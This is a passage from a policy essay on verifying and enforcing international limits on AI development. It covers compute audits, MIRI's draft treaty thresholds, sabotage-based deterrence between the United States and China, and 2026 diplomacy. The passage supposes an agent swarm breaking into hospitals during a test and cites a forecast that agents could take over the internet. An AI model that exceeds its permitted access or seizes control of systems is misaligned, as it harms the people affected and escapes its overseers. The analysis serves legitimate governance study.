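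From outside, a data centre that is training a new model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to see inside. They could measure traffic between the chips, since training usually needs far more of it than serving customers does. They could also make companies record each chip's work, then repeat some of it to check that the results match. If a company had falsified 1 per cent of its entries, inspectors who repeated 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Repeating recorded work would not reveal secret work done on chips that are not in the record.

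Embedded evaluators could learn things that measuring chips would not reveal, by reading research plans and asking staff why a project had changed. But letting Chinese officials into Anthropic, or American officials into DeepSeek, would be riskier than letting assessors from METR into Anthropic, because each government could steal the technology it was inspecting. The two countries could instead use neutral inspectors, or devices that report only whether a company has broken a rule, but both sides would have to trust the devices.

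Algorithms are even harder to control. A few people can keep a better training method in their heads and test it first on small models. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Inspectors of AI research would depend heavily on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

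A slowdown is also harder to check than a halt because inspectors can't treat every large training run as a violation. They have to work out how fast each model is improving, which would require access to the models themselves and an agreed measure of capability. Even OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet have such a measure.

Some supporters of a deal think it is a mistake to wait for perfect verification technology. They would start with a rough agreement, checked mainly by human auditors, and use the time gained to develop better verification. These checks would probably catch a large, open violation, but it is much less certain that they would reassure two governments that suspect each other of hiding things.

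### The draft treaty

In 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed a treaty designed around what inspectors can count. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, and verification would be central because the members would not trust one another. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the treaty as one example of an agreement that could prohibit superintelligence.

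Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also ban more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the first limit. People could keep using existing models that their governments judged safe, but nobody could train a new one with as much computation as GPT-4.

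Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to be in a registered and monitored building. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Sixteen is a sensible limit because, at that rate, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform enough operations for a training run to require monitoring, and five years to perform enough for it to be banned.

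A developer could still break the treaty at a secret site. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level of training compute in about a month while drawing around 1.4 megawatts, half a per cent of Horinger's capacity. But a run a thousand times as large would take the same cluster 80 years, so the limits can prevent very large runs without perfect enforcement.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limits on chips. If researchers tripled the efficiency of training each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ does today, which is more than GPT-4's training used. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to prohibit research that would advance superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This is the weakest part of the plan, because governments would have to decide which ideas in computer science were dangerous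 and stop people from pursuing them, and a country that cheated successfully would get further with every year of secret work.

A treaty would also have to deal with countries that refused to join. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Enforcing a treaty this way against any nuclear power would be dangerous, so it could work only if the countries most able to build a superintelligence wanted it to.

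The treaty would be most valuable if AI is close to the dangerous level and only an enormous training run can reach it. It would also require a large sacrifice, because people would give up the benefits of better models for as long as it lasted. Someone who expects AI to remain controllable would reasonably see little point in accepting such limits.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, propose a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. If one country seemed about to gain control of the world through AI, the others would sabotage its project. Knowing this, no country would try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

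A threatened government could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run or damage the equipment. If that failed, it could attack openly with cyberweapons and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the great powers are already more or less in this position, because large data centres are conspicuous and vulnerable. They recommend that governments make clear what would provoke an attack and build data centres far from cities.

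This idea is appealing because it doesn't require trust. A country that rejected inspections because it didn't believe developers could lose control of an AI might still hold back for fear of sabotage. The threat might even persuade governments to accept inspectors, since a country that could prove its data centre was harmless would be safer from attack.

But sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation in its timing. A country with missile submarines can retaliate after an attack, whereas a saboteur has to discover the rival's project and stop it before it finishes. If spies have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a secret project in time and an attack has a 70 per cent chance of stopping it, the project still has a 44 per cent chance of succeeding (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). Some governments would accept those odds if they thought superintelligence would determine which countries held power this century.

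The trigger for the attack is also hard to define. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and no particular week in that period marked the start of a bid for world domination. A government might bomb a company that was automating routine programming if it set the threshold too low, or act too late if it set the threshold too high.

Sabotage may only delay a project or drive it into hiding. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret effort to build a bomb. An AI project is easier to move than a reactor, since staff can copy a finished model to another building before an attack. An airstrike on the territory of a nuclear power could also start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

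The American advantage in computers gives rivals more reason to attack early, an incentive that Katzke and Futerman describe. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. He argues that an overwhelming lead may reassure Washington while convincing Beijing that it has little time left to act.

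Countries will probably spy on and interfere with each other's AI projects whether or not doing so becomes official doctrine. That gives a front-runner some reason to hold back, but it is too unreliable to replace an agreement.

### Washington and Beijing

The two governments have made a small start. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold continuing talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

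The two governments were far apart even on wording. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, and China's uses "AI" throughout. Neither account contains a promise about superintelligence in the usual sense.

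An incident channel would not limit what either country builds, but it could still prevent a disaster. Suppose a swarm of agents from an American company broke into Chinese hospitals during a test. Chinese officials might take it for a military attack, and a quick call could explain what had happened and help both sides stop the agents. But the other side might not take the call. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

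China has shown some willingness to discuss AI safety. In Washington, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following year China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with headquarters in Shanghai.

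Beijing rejected Amodei's version of a slowdown. His September essay also asked the American government to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. China's foreign ministry called it fearmongering, and the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation later while trying to hold the country back now.

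He has a point. Chip controls help preserve the lead that Amodei wants to spend on safety, but they also give China a reason to treat any proposed slowdown as a trick. American negotiators could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but relaxing them would shorten the lead and might leave the United States worse off if China cheated. Singer thinks China's attitude may change once its own companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their models. If so, sharing details of incidents could do more to secure an agreement than any argument from an American chief executive.

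The American president is also an obstacle. A week after Xi's visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). That leaves the incident channel and the dialogue as the main official routes for cooperation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop verification technology together. Governments could do both without first agreeing to slow down, and the tools would be ready if they later decided to.

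On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on all countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks, Al Jazeera reported. The UN can bring in countries that have no frontier developers but would suffer from a disaster. It cannot make the United States or China open their data centres, and either country can veto any binding Security Council resolution. Amodei thinks a swarm of agents might become able to take over the internet by September 2027, two months before Guterres's deadline.
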